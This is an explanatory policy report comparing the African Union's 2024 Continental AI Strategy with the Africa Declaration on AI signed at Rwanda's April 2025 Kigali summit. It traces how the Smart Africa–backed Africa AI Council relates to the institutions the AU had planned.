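# Paul Kagame's 2025 Kigali AI summit and the African Union's Continental AI Strategy

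## What did the African Union adopt in 2024, and what is Smart Africa?

In July 2024 ministers of the African Union (AU), the organisation of Africa's 55 member states, endorsed a Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy (the Strategy). Nine months later, in April 2025, Rwanda hosted a summit in Kigali that produced a separate text, the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence (the Declaration), with its own council and fund. Africa therefore has two continent-wide AI efforts, and it is not obvious where the Rwanda-led one carries out the AU's plan, repeats it or departs from it. The answer depends partly on who may act for the AU and partly on Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, international bodies and companies that is separate from the AU and whose board later set up the Kigali council.

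### How the African Union decides

The Assembly, made up of heads of state and government, is the AU's highest body and takes its most important decisions. The Executive Council, a council of ministers, ranks below it. In practice these are foreign ministers, as allAfrica (2024) reported of the February 2024 session. The AU Commission in Addis Ababa is the permanent secretariat, which drafts and coordinates policies. Ministers for a particular field also meet in specialised technical committees, which send proposals to the Executive Council. AI policy went through the committee for communication and information technology.

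The African Union's Executive Council endorsed the Strategy at its session in Accra, Ghana, on 18–19 July 2024, together with the African Digital Compact, a common position for negotiations at the United Nations. The session's record, *Decisions* (2024), "requests" member states to support the implementation of both, to promote the Strategy in global talks on AI governance and to ensure energy access. It sets no deadline for states to act, no duty to report and no penalty.

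The AU can be much firmer than this. At the same session, the Council imposed sanctions on more than twenty member states that had fallen behind on their contributions, using a power the Assembly had delegated to it. Under its rules of procedure, the Council can also issue regulations and directives, which bind member states, and recommendations and declarations, which do not. The paragraphs on the Strategy are not labelled as a regulation or a directive, so a government that never writes an AI policy breaks no AU rule.

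The Council asked the Commission to organise an African conference on AI in 2025, to develop AI strategies for critical sectors such as education, agriculture, health and industry, and to submit the Strategy to the UN Secretary-General. The Commission has limited money for this work. The African Union gave it about $256 million of its $608 million budget for 2025, and international partners were to supply 58 per cent of the total budget.

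### From the conceptual framework to Accra

The Strategy took five years to develop. In 2019 the ministers responsible for communication and ICT, meeting in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, asked for a working group on AI to study a common African stance, a continent-wide framework for building skills, and a think tank to assess joint projects. In November 2023 the same ministerial committee approved a conceptual framework of the strategy's main elements. The Executive Council endorsed the framework in February 2024 and told the Commission to speed up the drafting.

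The African Union Commission held open online consultations on the strategy from 19 to 24 April, according to the African Union's *Multistakeholder Consultative Sessions on the Development of a Continental Strategy* (2024). The four themes were opportunities, risks, capabilities and cooperation. Each theme got a half-hour panel and an hour of questions, and written comments were due by 25 April. *An In-Depth Analysis of the AU -AI Continental Strategy*, by CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, argues that the process drew on experts from across the continent but gave too little weight to the most vulnerable users. This criticism seems plausible, since the sessions were held online and over only six days.

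By May, the African Union had a full text, the *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), written with technical and financial support from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. It is close to the final July version, with two notable differences. The draft's summary lists fourteen action areas, while the final version's lists fifteen, adding information integrity and media literacy, which the draft covered only in a later chapter. The draft's table of contents also includes an "Implementation Plan" with a summary of actions and outcomes. The July text replaces that summary with a short passage on mobilising resources and makes the Commission responsible for writing a plan.

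The African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024) reports that more than 130 ministers and experts met online from 11 to 13 June 2024 and unanimously endorsed the Strategy. They sent it to the Executive Council to consider in July. They also gave the AU a mandate to organise a continental AI summit, so holding one was already AU policy ten months before the Kigali summit.

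### What the Strategy contains

The summary of the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) lists five focus areas: harnessing AI's benefits, building capabilities, minimising risks, stimulating investment and fostering cooperation. The main text adds a sixth, governance and regulation, which the summary includes under risk. The fifteen action areas fall under these headings roughly as follows, in chapter order.

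| Focus area | Action areas |
|---|---|
| Governance (separate only in the main text) | 1. AI governance and regulation, regional and national |
| Harnessing benefits | 2. AI in the public sector; 3. AI in priority sectors; 4. AI in private firms, including small ones; 5. Start-ups |
| Building capabilities | 6. Datasets and computing; 7. Information integrity and media literacy; 8. Skills and talent; 9. Research and innovation |
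| Minimising risks | 10. Ethical principles; 11. Technical standards for safety and security |
| Stimulating investment | 12. Public and private investment |
| Fostering cooperation | 13. Cooperation within Africa; 14. African participation in global AI governance; 15. Partnerships with the rest of the world |

Each heading contains recommendations followed by concrete actions, well over a hundred in all, which vary widely in importance. Some are workshops and web portals. Others would create new institutions, including an advisory board on AI and a high-level coordination mechanism under the Commission, or provide new money, for example through a regional fund for responsible AI. The top three sectors for adoption are agriculture, health and education.

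Eight principles guide the strategy. The most distinctive is "Local First", which says AI in Africa should address African problems such as food security, health care and water management, using local talent and respecting local customs. The others are people-centred development, human rights and dignity, peace and prosperity, inclusion and diversity, ethics and transparency, cooperation and integration, and skills and public awareness. The human rights principle has a legal basis in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, but "Local First" has none. CIPIT argued that "Local First" needs specific guidelines for each stage of an AI system's life before it can guide anyone, because the economies it covers differ so much.

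The account of risks is broader than the usual list of bias and lost jobs, though both are there. The African Union sorts them into four groups:

- Environmental risks: the energy that AI systems consume, the fresh water that cools data centres in regions already short of it, and electronic waste.
- Risks within the systems themselves: discrimination learned from biased data, and the misuse of personal data.
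- Structural risks: wider gaps between men and women, job losses, a growing divide between those with and without access to AI, and the unlicensed use of creative work.
- Risks to African values: disinformation and election manipulation, unlawful surveillance, and the appropriation or distortion of indigenous knowledge.

A later chapter covers safety and security, including military use. It describes a feedback loop in which an AI system wrongly predicts a conflict, one side raises its threat posture in response, and the other side does the same. As remedies, the Strategy proposes an expert group on peace and security, a centre of excellence on AI safety and an annual conference. It also tasks the Commission with leading Africa's part in global debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI", but doesn't explain that phrase further.

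Member states have "the ultimate and critical responsibility" for what the AU calls domesticating the Strategy, which means turning it into national strategies, laws and budgets. The Commission's role is to give each country support suited to its starting point, and those starting points vary widely. By the AU's count in July 2024, only six countries had stand-alone AI strategies: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Internet use across the continent had doubled since 2015 but was still only 40 per cent.

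Rwanda was among the early movers. Its 2023 AI policy aims to make the country "Africa's AI lab" and a champion of responsible AI. The government had also created a Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR Rwanda) to support the use of AI in the state, and the centre later hosted the Kigali summit with Rwanda's ICT ministry. The Strategy recommends that AU members bid to host global AI events, but it doesn't give hosts authority over other members.

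CIPIT's central criticism was that if the work is left to governments, each may pick its own priorities, and some may simply copy foreign rules. Governments have different needs at home and several continental documents to choose from, since the AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, had already produced a white paper and a roadmap on AI. CIPIT was writing about documents from the AU and its agencies, but the risk is greater with a declaration from outside the AU.

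### The timetable and the implementation plan

The Strategy runs from 2025 to 2030, after preparatory work in 2024:

- Phase 1, 2025–2026: governance frameworks, national AI strategies, the raising of resources, and training for staff at the AU, in regional organisations and in member states. The advisory board and the centres of excellence also belong here.
- 2027: a midterm review, to refine the indicators and improve implementation.
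- Phase 2, from 2028: the core projects, on the basis of the review.

The Kigali summit therefore took place in the opening months of phase 1, when the AU planned to build its own institutions and seek funding. Phase 1 runs through December 2026.

The Strategy's schedule is so loose that it needs a working plan. Its first request to the Commission is for a five-year implementation plan that accounts for differences between member states in skills, infrastructure and digital readiness. That plan would presumably set out who does what, by when and with what budget, since the Strategy itself includes none of these details.

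It is unclear whether the plan exists. On 5 April 2025, the day after the signing in Kigali, Future Media News (2025) carried an AU release that described the AU as already supporting member states through "its five-year Implementation Plan". The AU does not appear to have published such a plan. In June 2026, the African Union's web page *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) offered the Strategy in four languages and links to four related frameworks, but no implementation plan. AUDA-NEPAD's *AI Roadmap for Africa* could easily be mistaken for the plan, but it predates the Strategy and came from a different body. Most likely, the Commission has an internal document or meant the Strategy's own timetable. In either case, nobody outside the AU can check progress against the plan, and any comparison with the Kigali initiative has to start from the Strategy's text.

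### Smart Africa and Paul Kagame

The Smart Africa alliance dates from 2013, when Kigali hosted the first Transform Africa Summit, a gathering on digital development that has since become the alliance's main event. Seven heads of state adopted the founding manifesto there, and the AU Assembly endorsed it in January 2014. The early agenda was broadband. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, recalled in a speech that the aim was to invest in connectivity and use it "as a springboard to develop more competitively" (Sabiiti, 2025, *Kigali To Conakry, Kagame Reflects on How AI Can Transform Africa*). The 2025 summit, held in Conakry, Guinea, had AI as its theme.

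Every African state belongs to the AU, whereas Smart Africa has around forty governments that chose to join, and companies and international organisations also take part. Smart Africa's board can commit the alliance, but its decisions are not decisions of the AU's 55 members, even when many of the same presidents attend.

Kagame chairs that board and chaired its twelfth meeting, in Conakry. The AU Commission and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications and digital technology, co-chair Smart Africa's Steering Committee. The Declaration puts the Kigali council under this committee's leadership. The Commission is therefore both the secretariat responsible for the Strategy and a co-chair within the alliance behind the Kigali initiative.

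Kagame chaired the AU in 2018 and led the reform of its institutions from 2016 until February 2024, when the Assembly appointed President William Ruto of Kenya as the reform's new champion. Kagame held neither post by the time of the Kigali summit, which he opened as president of the host country. His standing on digital policy across the continent came from Smart Africa.

The two organisations had also worked together on AI before Kigali. The African Union thanks several dozen people for substantive contributions to the Strategy, including Olivier Gakwaya of Smart Africa and officials from the African Development Bank, UNESCO and the UN Economic Commission for Africa. Smart Africa therefore contributed to the AU's plan and knew what was in it, although the acknowledgement does not show how much of the text Gakwaya shaped.

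The Strategy also cites Smart Africa's *AI for Africa Blueprint*, a guide that the alliance developed with several partners, among earlier regional efforts. According to the AU's summary, the Blueprint emphasises human capital, the path of AI "from lab to market", networking, infrastructure and regulation. All five reappear in the Strategy's action areas, but this is weak evidence of borrowing, since nearly every national AI strategy of those years covers skills, infrastructure and rules. Because of this overlap, a later Smart Africa initiative could resemble the AU's plan without having copied it.

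## What was agreed in Kigali, and how closely does it follow the Strategy?

The Global AI Summit on Africa took place in Kigali on 3 and 4 April 2025. C4IR Rwanda and the Rwandan ICT ministry hosted it in collaboration with the World Economic Forum. C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025) reports more than 2,000 delegates of at least 97 nationalities. The theme was how AI might create work and economic opportunities for Africa's young population. The programme included remarks by Bill Gates and by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and sessions on data, health, agriculture and education.

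The AU was a prominent guest. Lerato Mataboge, its commissioner for infrastructure and energy, gave a keynote on the first morning, and Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, who chairs the AU Commission, sat on the main panel with Kagame and the president of Togo. According to Xinhua's *AU Commission chief urges Africa to mobilize resources for AI development*, Youssouf presented the Strategy's timetable at the summit.

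The AU Commission apparently did not lead the work on the Declaration. Etyang (2025), in *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at Global Summit*, describes the text as the work of more than fifty countries, facilitated by Smart Africa, C4IR Rwanda and Qhala. The three facilitators probably drafted it. Qhala is a technology company that has also contributed to the national AI strategies of Kenya and Nigeria. The article relies heavily on Qhala's own account and may overstate the company's share of the work.

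The organisers don't seem to have published a budget or a full list of sponsors. According to Etyang, the Gates Foundation supported the Declaration, and the Mastercard Foundation's *Global AI Summit on Africa* confirms its support for a youth session. *Gates Foundation to fund AI scaling hubs in Africa* (Langat, 2025) reports that the Gates Foundation also signed a separate three-year, $7.5 million partnership with Rwanda on the sidelines, to set up an AI hub at C4IR Rwanda rather than to fund the summit. The Rwandan state also promoted the event in the United States, where a firm called Yorktown Solutions distributed C4IR Rwanda's summit page on behalf of the Rwanda Development Board and filed a copy with the US Justice Department.

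### Has the African Union held its own summit?

In June 2024, AU ministers asked the AU to organise a continental AI summit, and a month later the Executive Council asked for an African conference on AI in 2025. Rwanda's summit met neither request because the AU didn't organise it. Holding it was still consistent with the Strategy's advice that member states bid for global AI events, but the Strategy does not provide for a host to launch a continental declaration at one.

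About six weeks after Kigali, the AU Commission, together with the Ethiopian government and the Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank, held a high-level dialogue on developing and regulating AI. It was part of a technology fair in Addis Ababa and drew participants from more than forty African countries, according to the African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority as High-Level Dialogue Calls for Investment* (2025). Much of the discussion was about how little AI capacity Africa has and how unevenly it is spread. Selma Malika Haddadi, the Commission's deputy chairperson, said Africa had 1 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Mataboge pointed out that Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt had received over 83 per cent of the funding for African AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025.

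The closing communiqué declared AI a strategic priority and committed participants to develop infrastructure, datasets, computing and skills together. These commitments resemble the promises governments had just made in Kigali, but the AU's release does not mention the Declaration, the Council or the Fund. It presents the dialogue as building on the Strategy alone.

A better candidate for the missing summit is an event in Cape Town on 30 September 2025, which the AU called the "G20 - African Union AI for Africa Summit". It isn't clear how far the AU was responsible for it. BMZ Digital.Global's *AI for Africa Conference 2025* (2025) names the South African government as host, with UNESCO's support. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, congratulated South Africa, UNESCO and the AU on organising it. The event could reasonably count as the conference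 that the Executive Council wanted in 2025, though South Africa held it as part of its G20 presidency and non-African governments were also invited. Haddadi's *Keynote Statement* at the event cited the Strategy as the source of Africa's principles on AI and did not mention the Declaration.

The AU had promised to hold a second Addis Ababa dialogue during its February 2026 summit. AI came up that weekend, but ITWeb Africa's *AU Summit highlights Africa's AI ambitions* leads with the plans of Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, and it is uncertain whether the dialogue took place as a separate event.

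### Kagame's argument

Kagame's speech on the opening day was short and mostly about economics. He argued that a few countries dominate AI and that geopolitical competition is overshadowing its benefits. Africa "cannot afford to be left behind, once again playing catch-up", he said, so it has to "adapt, cooperate and compete". The text Kagame published has "adapt"; The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, quoted him as saying "adopt", and many quotations repeat that version. The difference is small, but "adapt" fits the rest of the speech better, because he went on to discuss what has to be in place before anyone can adopt AI.

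He named three priorities for investment:

- **Digital infrastructure.** AI cannot be deployed without reliable fast internet and electricity. For the moment, Kagame said, Africa should return "to the drawing board" and get its connectivity right first.
- **The workforce.** Africa needs its own data scientists, engineers and cybersecurity experts.
- **Continental integration.** Entrepreneurs struggle to expand across borders, and Kagame largely blamed the differences between national regulations. Integration would harmonise the rules for AI and help governments raise money together.

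He was more cautious about AI than the summit's publicity might suggest. He said there was "still a lot of uncertainty", especially over privacy and safety, and that involving AI too much in politics would be dangerous. He proposed no remedy for either problem. He also thanked the AU, Smart Africa and the ITU for championing the Africa AI Council, presenting it as a joint initiative from the start. All three of his priorities are in the Strategy, although the speech does not mention it.

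At the Transform Africa Summit in Conakry in November 2025, Kagame said that success with AI would depend on "which problems we choose to apply it to" as well as on speed, and that he expected AI to contribute 5 per cent of Rwanda's GDP, according to his own site, paulkagame.rw (2025). His point about choosing problems is close to the Strategy's "Local First" principle. Sabiiti quotes him as telling the Smart Africa board that "every delay takes away Africa's credibility."

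When Kagame addressed the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026, he kept infrastructure and skills as priorities but replaced the third, continental integration, with accountability, by which he meant governance that builds trust and transparency. Perhaps he left out integration because the audience was global. He said closing the connectivity gap had always been the top priority, "but now, we have to pivot" to investing in AI. In Kigali, he had treated connectivity as the first step. Most Africans were still offline by the AU's 2024 count, so the pivot means expanding connectivity and investing in AI at the same time.

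Kagame was in Geneva partly to launch the AI for Good Global Commission, which he co-chairs with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. allAfrica's *Kagame Says Investing in Africa's AI Solutions a Win for Everyone* (2026) lists 44 founding members, including the heads of Nvidia and Amazon. The commission has a worldwide remit and is separate from both the AU's plan and the Africa AI Council.

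### The seven commitments

The Declaration fills only five pages, including the French version, as the law firm Deneys notes in *A is for Africa*. C4IR Rwanda's summit page links to the official text, and AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces it with the list of signatories. The preamble describes the Declaration as "in alignment with" the Strategy, Smart Africa's Blueprint, two AU instruments on data and cybersecurity, and the UN's Global Digital Compact. The Declaration then sets out principles, objectives and seven commitments. Nearly all the commitments have a close counterpart in the Strategy.

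| Commitment | What the signatories promise or endorse | Nearest action areas in the Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | AI education at all levels, stronger PhD programmes, public AI literacy, a scientific panel | 7, 8 and 9: literacy, skills, research |
| Data | African open datasets and open models; data governance that complies with the AU's Data Policy Framework | 6: datasets |
| Computing | "Sovereign" computing in every region, regional data centres, affordable access for universities and start-ups | 6: computing |
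| Market | Regional incubation hubs, "Africa-first" procurement, sandboxes tied to the African free trade area | 4 and 5: private firms, start-ups |
| Investment | A $60 billion Africa AI Fund | 12: public and private investment |
| Governance | National policies aligned with the Strategy, a platform for sharing knowledge, rules for cross-border data | 1 and 13: regulation, cooperation within Africa |
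| Institutional cooperation | The Africa AI Council | 13: cooperation within Africa |

The two texts overlap most on talent, data and computing. Both call for AI teaching from school to university, open and diverse datasets, and shared high-performance computers. On governance, the signatories support national policies "aligned with the African Union AI Continental Strategy", so a government that wrote a national AI strategy on the AU's model would be carrying out both documents.

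The Declaration specifies a sum of money for the Fund, whereas the Strategy had proposed a regional fund without naming an amount. It also introduces "Africa-first" procurement, presumably a preference for African suppliers when governments buy AI systems. This goes further than the AU's "Local First" principle, which concerns the problems AI should address and the talent that should work on them. A purchasing preference would affect contracts, and could raise costs where no African supplier offers a comparable product. The Declaration doesn't define an African supplier or say how strong the preference should be.

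The third addition is the signatories' promise of a regulatory sandbox for the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), an agreement to lower trade barriers across the continent. In a regulatory sandbox, firms can test products under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply. The Strategy also mentions sandboxes, chiefly as a way to open up data. Tying one to the free trade area addresses the problem Kagame described of start-ups that cannot expand beyond their home market. Wamkele Mene, who heads the AfCFTA secretariat, spoke in Kigali, and Qhala ran a workshop on sandboxes there with AfCFTA and Google.

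The Declaration leaves out much of the Strategy's material on risk:

- **Military AI.** The Strategy has a passage on military use and calls for an expert group on peace and security. The Declaration does not touch the subject.
- **Safety.** The AU Commission is supposed to host an annual conference on AI safety and security. The Declaration refers to the earlier summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, but plans no safety meeting or testing of its own.
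- **Oversight.** The first of the AU's action areas is a system of governance at both regional and national level. The Declaration sets up no independent oversight with a route to redress for people whom an AI system has harmed, and no regional ethics board.
- **Gender equality.** The Strategy has a section on it. The Declaration speaks of inclusion, diversity and equity without ever mentioning women or gender.

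A single guiding principle covers most of this, requiring safeguards to "prevent harm and protect privacy, ethics, transparency, and explainability". The five-page text couldn't include everything, and the drafters chose to repeat the parts of the Strategy about building an AI industry. Governments that align their policies with the Strategy would still take on its chapters on risk. The drafters also left out electricity, which Kagame had put at the top of his list the day before the signing.

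The wording gets weaker as the text goes on. On talent, data, computing and markets, the signatories write "we shall". The Fund "will be established", but by whom is not specified. On national policies, the signatories "support" adoption, and they "endorse" the Council. None of the commitments has a deadline or reporting requirement, and only the Council has a named body in charge, Smart Africa's Steering Committee. Backer (2025), in *The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a reviewer at the magazine CIO Africa who found the text bold and comprehensive but "very, very fluffy in parts". Backer thought it natural for such a document to offer a bit of everything, and saw some value in a common position that larger powers had not written.

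### What the signatures mean

The signatories signed as "ministers and officials, duly authorized to that effect". The text has no provisions on ratification, entry into force or disputes, which a treaty would normally include. Digital Policy Alert's *Delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed Africa Declaration*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, classifies the declaration as a "bi- or plurilateral agreement". The declaration is best understood as a political promise between governments. Unlike the Strategy, it did not go through the AU's ministerial committee and Executive Council.

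The AU is on the list of signatories, but the list doesn't name individuals. *AI is not Africa's savior* (Okolo, 2025), an essay for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes this signatory as the AU's secretariat. That seems plausible, since Youssouf and Mataboge were both in Kigali. As the secretariat, the Commission can promise its own cooperation, but only the Executive Council or the Assembly could have adopted the text for the member states.

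Neither the Declaration nor the Strategy is binding, so in practice they differ less than this suggests. A minister's signature is arguably a more direct promise than a decision the Executive Council takes for all member states. The documents do differ in follow-through, because the Executive Council gave the Commission tasks when it endorsed the Strategy, whereas nobody in the AU has to report on the Declaration.

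The Assembly could still endorse the Kigali text. It once endorsed Smart Africa's founding manifesto, and it continues to adopt texts from conferences that individual members host. The African Union's *Decisions, Declarations and Resolutions* (2026), from the February 2026 session, includes endorsements of an Algiers declaration on colonial crimes and the final declaration of a Pan-African congress in Togo. The same session commended Kagame for his work as the AU's leader on domestic health financing. It is unclear whether the Assembly has endorsed the Kigali text, and the AU's speeches and releases on AI from later in 2025 refer to the Strategy instead.

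Accounts of how many states signed also differ, but the best-supported figure is 52. The reproduced list has 54 entries, which are 52 states, the AU and Smart Africa. CIL's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology In International Law* (2025), a newsletter from the Centre for International Law in Singapore, gives the same breakdown. Okolo gives a figure of 49 states but doesn't list them. Her essay appeared in August, three months after the newsletter, so her figure is unlikely to be an early count made before other states signed. Werner's *African Leaders Sign Landmark AI Declaration in Kigali, Pledge $60 Billion Fund* (2025) reports that all 55 AU members endorsed the text, but the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic are not on the list.

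None of the three governments seems to have explained its absence publicly. C4IR Rwanda's page lists Tanzania's education minister as a speaker, so a missing signature doesn't necessarily mean a boycott. Okolo believed, from her own observation, that the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo explained a different absence, that of European and North American development agencies. She read the small number of AU staff at the summit as a further sign of tension.

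### Is AI the right priority?

Okolo, who took part in the summit, objects mainly to what she calls technosolutionism, the belief that technology can solve social problems. At a session sponsored by Google, Sand Technologies and the African Leadership University, participants received a report claiming that AI was "the Only Way to Transform Critical Sectors in Sub-Saharan Africa". Companies have an obvious interest in such claims, she argues, because African governments may be their largest customers on the continent. She also worries that larger countries with more money for AI could pull further ahead of small ones, which matches the pattern in Mataboge's funding figures for start-ups.

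She is less critical of the Declaration itself. She welcomes it as the continent's first cohesive agreement on AI, though that description overlooks the Strategy. She doubts that governments will follow through, because earlier international declarations on AI were vague about implementation and about what happened to the money. Her doubt is reasonable, since the Kigali text sets no dates and names no body except the Council to carry out its promises.

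Kagame gave much of a fair answer to the criticism of technosolutionism at the summit, when he put power, internet access and training ahead of AI. Most of the Declaration's promises are also groundwork, such as degrees, datasets and data centres. *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa*, by Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that took part in the summit, welcomes the way the Declaration combines parts of existing strategies. Okolo herself concedes that investing in electricity, telecommunications and education for the sake of AI could improve health care, farming and government even if the AI boom ends.

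This answer works better for the speech than for the Declaration. The benefits Okolo has in mind come mainly from general infrastructure, especially stable electricity, which the signatories did not promise. They did promise data centres, which need a lot of power. If governments build those without expanding the power supply, AI would compete with homes and clinics for electricity, and her objection would stand.

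## Is the Africa AI Council the body the African Union had planned?

The Africa AI Council (the Council) is further along than most of the Declaration's promises. It has 15 members and six working groups, and it has met at least once. But the AU had planned several AI bodies of its own, and the Council doesn't quite match any of them.

### The bodies in the Strategy

In the Strategy, the African Union proposes four standing bodies on AI:

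| Body | Planned job | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory board on AI | Research on governance, technical assistance and training for policymakers, serving both the AU and its members | No AU board with this remit appears to exist |
| Regional AI ethics board | Independent review of applications from research groups that want to build large new AI systems | No sign of it |
| Expert group on peace and security | Assessing AI's effects on peace and security, and strengthening Africa's part in global talks on them | Exists as an AU advisory group |
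| High-level coordination mechanism | Bringing together member states, regional economic communities and AU organs, with the Commission overseeing | No sign of it |

Only the advisory board has a date, and the Commission has until the end of December to meet it.

The expert group is the only planned body that clearly exists. The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026), from a ministerial meeting on 16 April, lists a briefing by Samson Itodo, who chairs the AU's advisory group on AI. The Peace and Security Council, the AU's standing body on conflict, is unrelated to the Africa AI Council. Itodo's group covers governance as well as peace and security, so it overlaps a little with the planned advisory board. But its main tasks are to study and report on risks, while the board was also supposed to train officials and give governments technical help.

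The ethics board was the most ambitious of the four ideas and perhaps the least practical. The Strategy doesn't specify whether the board could refuse an application, and most large AI systems come from American and Chinese companies, which would have no obvious reason to apply.

Another, looser recommendation in the Strategy fits the Council better. It calls for "bodies/councils" at national and regional levels, with all stakeholders on them, to oversee the development of AI governance frameworks. It does not specify who should create the regional ones.

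### From Rabat to Conakry

Smart Africa announced the Council on 4 February 2025, at a high-level meeting on AI in Rabat, Morocco. Benamara (2025) reports in *Smart Africa Forms AI Council to Shape Africa’s AI Future* that the alliance planned to unveil all 15 members at the Kigali summit two months later. C4IR Rwanda and Qhala, which also helped facilitate the Declaration, would work on the Council's strategy and secretariat. Qhala had raised start-up money from the Gates Foundation for the strategic plan.

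Smart Africa's Steering Committee endorsed the creation of the Council at a meeting in Kigali, as did the Declaration's signatories, but the unveiling didn't happen there and nobody named any members. According to CIO Africa's *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council*, the committee told Smart Africa's secretariat to consult member states and bring an operational plan to the next Transform Africa Summit, then due in Kigali in July. Smart Africa had apparently announced the Council before its member states had settled how it should work.

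The alliance then invited public nominations for the Council and its working groups, with a deadline of 12 September. The summit moved to Conakry and to November, and Kagame's board formally established the Council there. Smart Africa's press release, published on allAfrica as *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), reports more than 400 applications from 57 nationalities, so some applicants must have been non-African. Smart Africa, the AU Commission and the ITU led the selection.

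### Who sits on it, and whom it advises

The members fall into two groups:

- **Seven ICT ministers**, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe.
- **Eight "independent members"**: Paulin Basinga of the Gates Foundation, Karim Beguir of the AI company InstaDeep, Yasser Shaker of the telecoms operator Orange, Akua Gyekye of Microsoft, Alex Okosi of Google, Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Languages Hub, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, and Walid Naffati, who runs the Tunisian outlet Tunisie Haut Débit.

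The ministers include at least one from each of the AU's five regions, but none from Egypt or South Africa. "Independent" can only mean independent of government, since four of the eight independent members work for companies that sell AI, cloud or telecoms services, and Marivate co-founded an AI start-up. The AU Commission, the regional economic communities, trade unions and human rights organisations have no seats on the Council itself.

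The Council's mandate is to provide "strategic, actionable recommendations", so it can advise but not bind anyone. Descriptions of its role have tended to go further. CIO Africa wrote that it would "spearhead continental coordination" on computing, data, skills, markets and policy. Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026) describes it as already leading and coordinating the work on national AI strategies. The difference between advising and coordinating matters because the AU had reserved coordination for a mechanism under the Commission.

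The Steering Committee oversees the Council, and Kagame's board oversees the committee. allAfrica describes the board as 42 heads of state, the AU commissioner for infrastructure and energy, the head of the ITU, and representatives of companies and development partners. The Commission therefore helped to choose the Council's members, co-chairs the committee over them and has a seat on the board. But the chain ends with the board and doesn't include the AU's Executive Council or Assembly. If the Council recommended common rules on moving data across borders, for example, Smart Africa could adopt them by itself, but the AU could adopt them only if someone, most likely the Commission, took them through the AU's own procedure.

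### The Council's record so far

The Council held its first in-person meeting in Barcelona in early March 2026, alongside the mobile industry's annual trade fair. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) reports that a Smart Africa director spoke of progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships, but it lists no decisions. Barcelona was a slightly awkward choice because the Strategy criticizes the holding of most AI governance meetings in rich countries, where travel costs keep Africans away. However, several members probably had other business at the fair.

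Since then, the Council does not appear to have published a recommendation, a work programme or a report. A year is not very long for a new body with seven ministers on it, but the Council could easily have published at least its working groups' priorities.

The most substantial work connected with the Council began before it had members. Lacina Koné, who heads Smart Africa, described it in mid-2025 at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a UN-backed gathering on internet policy. According to the transcript, *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (IGF, 2025), Koné said Smart Africa had gathered 18 or 19 national AI strategies and was comparing them with each other, with UN guidance on AI governance and with the AU's Strategy. He said about 90 per cent of the strategies dealt with ethics, inclusion and sustainability, but he was less sure that they would attract private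 investment.

This work is useful and close to what the AU itself had planned, since the Strategy includes assessing AI regulation across Africa and sharing experience between governments. Smart Africa intended to share the comparison with ICT ministers that July. The alliance does not seem to have released it publicly, so a government outside the alliance may never have seen it.

The African AI Scientific Panel, which the signatories promised in Kigali as part of their commitment on talent, is harder to trace. At the same session, Shikoh Gitau, Qhala's chief executive, mentioned a panel that Qhala was organising with Smart Africa's support. It would draw on young Africans on the continent and in the diaspora to help governments draft AI frameworks. This could have been the start of the Scientific Panel, but Gitau didn't use that name, and no list of members or publication appears to have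 followed.

### Part of the plan or a substitute for it?

One can reasonably argue that the Council is the AU's advisory board under another name. It was created within the AU's timetable, the Commission helped pick its members, and Koné said its work "has to be aligned" with the Strategy. The Commission also has little money for this work, and sharing an advisory body with Smart Africa would save it the cost of running its own.

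No AU organ appears to have adopted the Council as its own. Smart Africa describes itself as "endorsed by the African Union" in a statement quoted in Ghanaian Times' *Smart Africa Chief Lacina Koné to speak at Pan African AI Summit* (2026). That is a fair description of the alliance, but the Assembly endorsed the alliance eleven years before the Council existed.

The April communiqué also casts doubt on the idea that the AU regards the Council as its advisory board. In it, the African Union Peace and Security Council acknowledged two earlier gatherings on AI, the Addis Ababa dialogue of May 2025 and a start-up conference in Algiers. It did not mention the Kigali summit, Smart Africa or the Africa AI Council, even though the communiqué covers expert advice, funding and coordination. Ethiopia chaired the meeting, which may explain why the Addis Ababa dialogue was included, but not why ministers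 left out a council that the Commission had helped to set up five months earlier.

A more critical view is that the Council shifts coordination from the AU to an alliance with fewer members, in which companies have seats. Smart Africa's board includes 42 heads of state, so at least thirteen AU members have no place on it. At least ten of the 52 states that signed the Declaration therefore endorsed a Council that answers to a board they don't sit on. Those governments can ignore the Council's advice, but they have no say in what it works on.

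The company seats are also a problem because some members have a direct interest in what the Council recommends. Google and Microsoft could lose government contracts under a strict reading of the Declaration's "sovereign" computing and "Africa-first" procurement, but a looser reading might let them qualify through a local data centre. The announcement of the members contains no rule on conflicts of interest.

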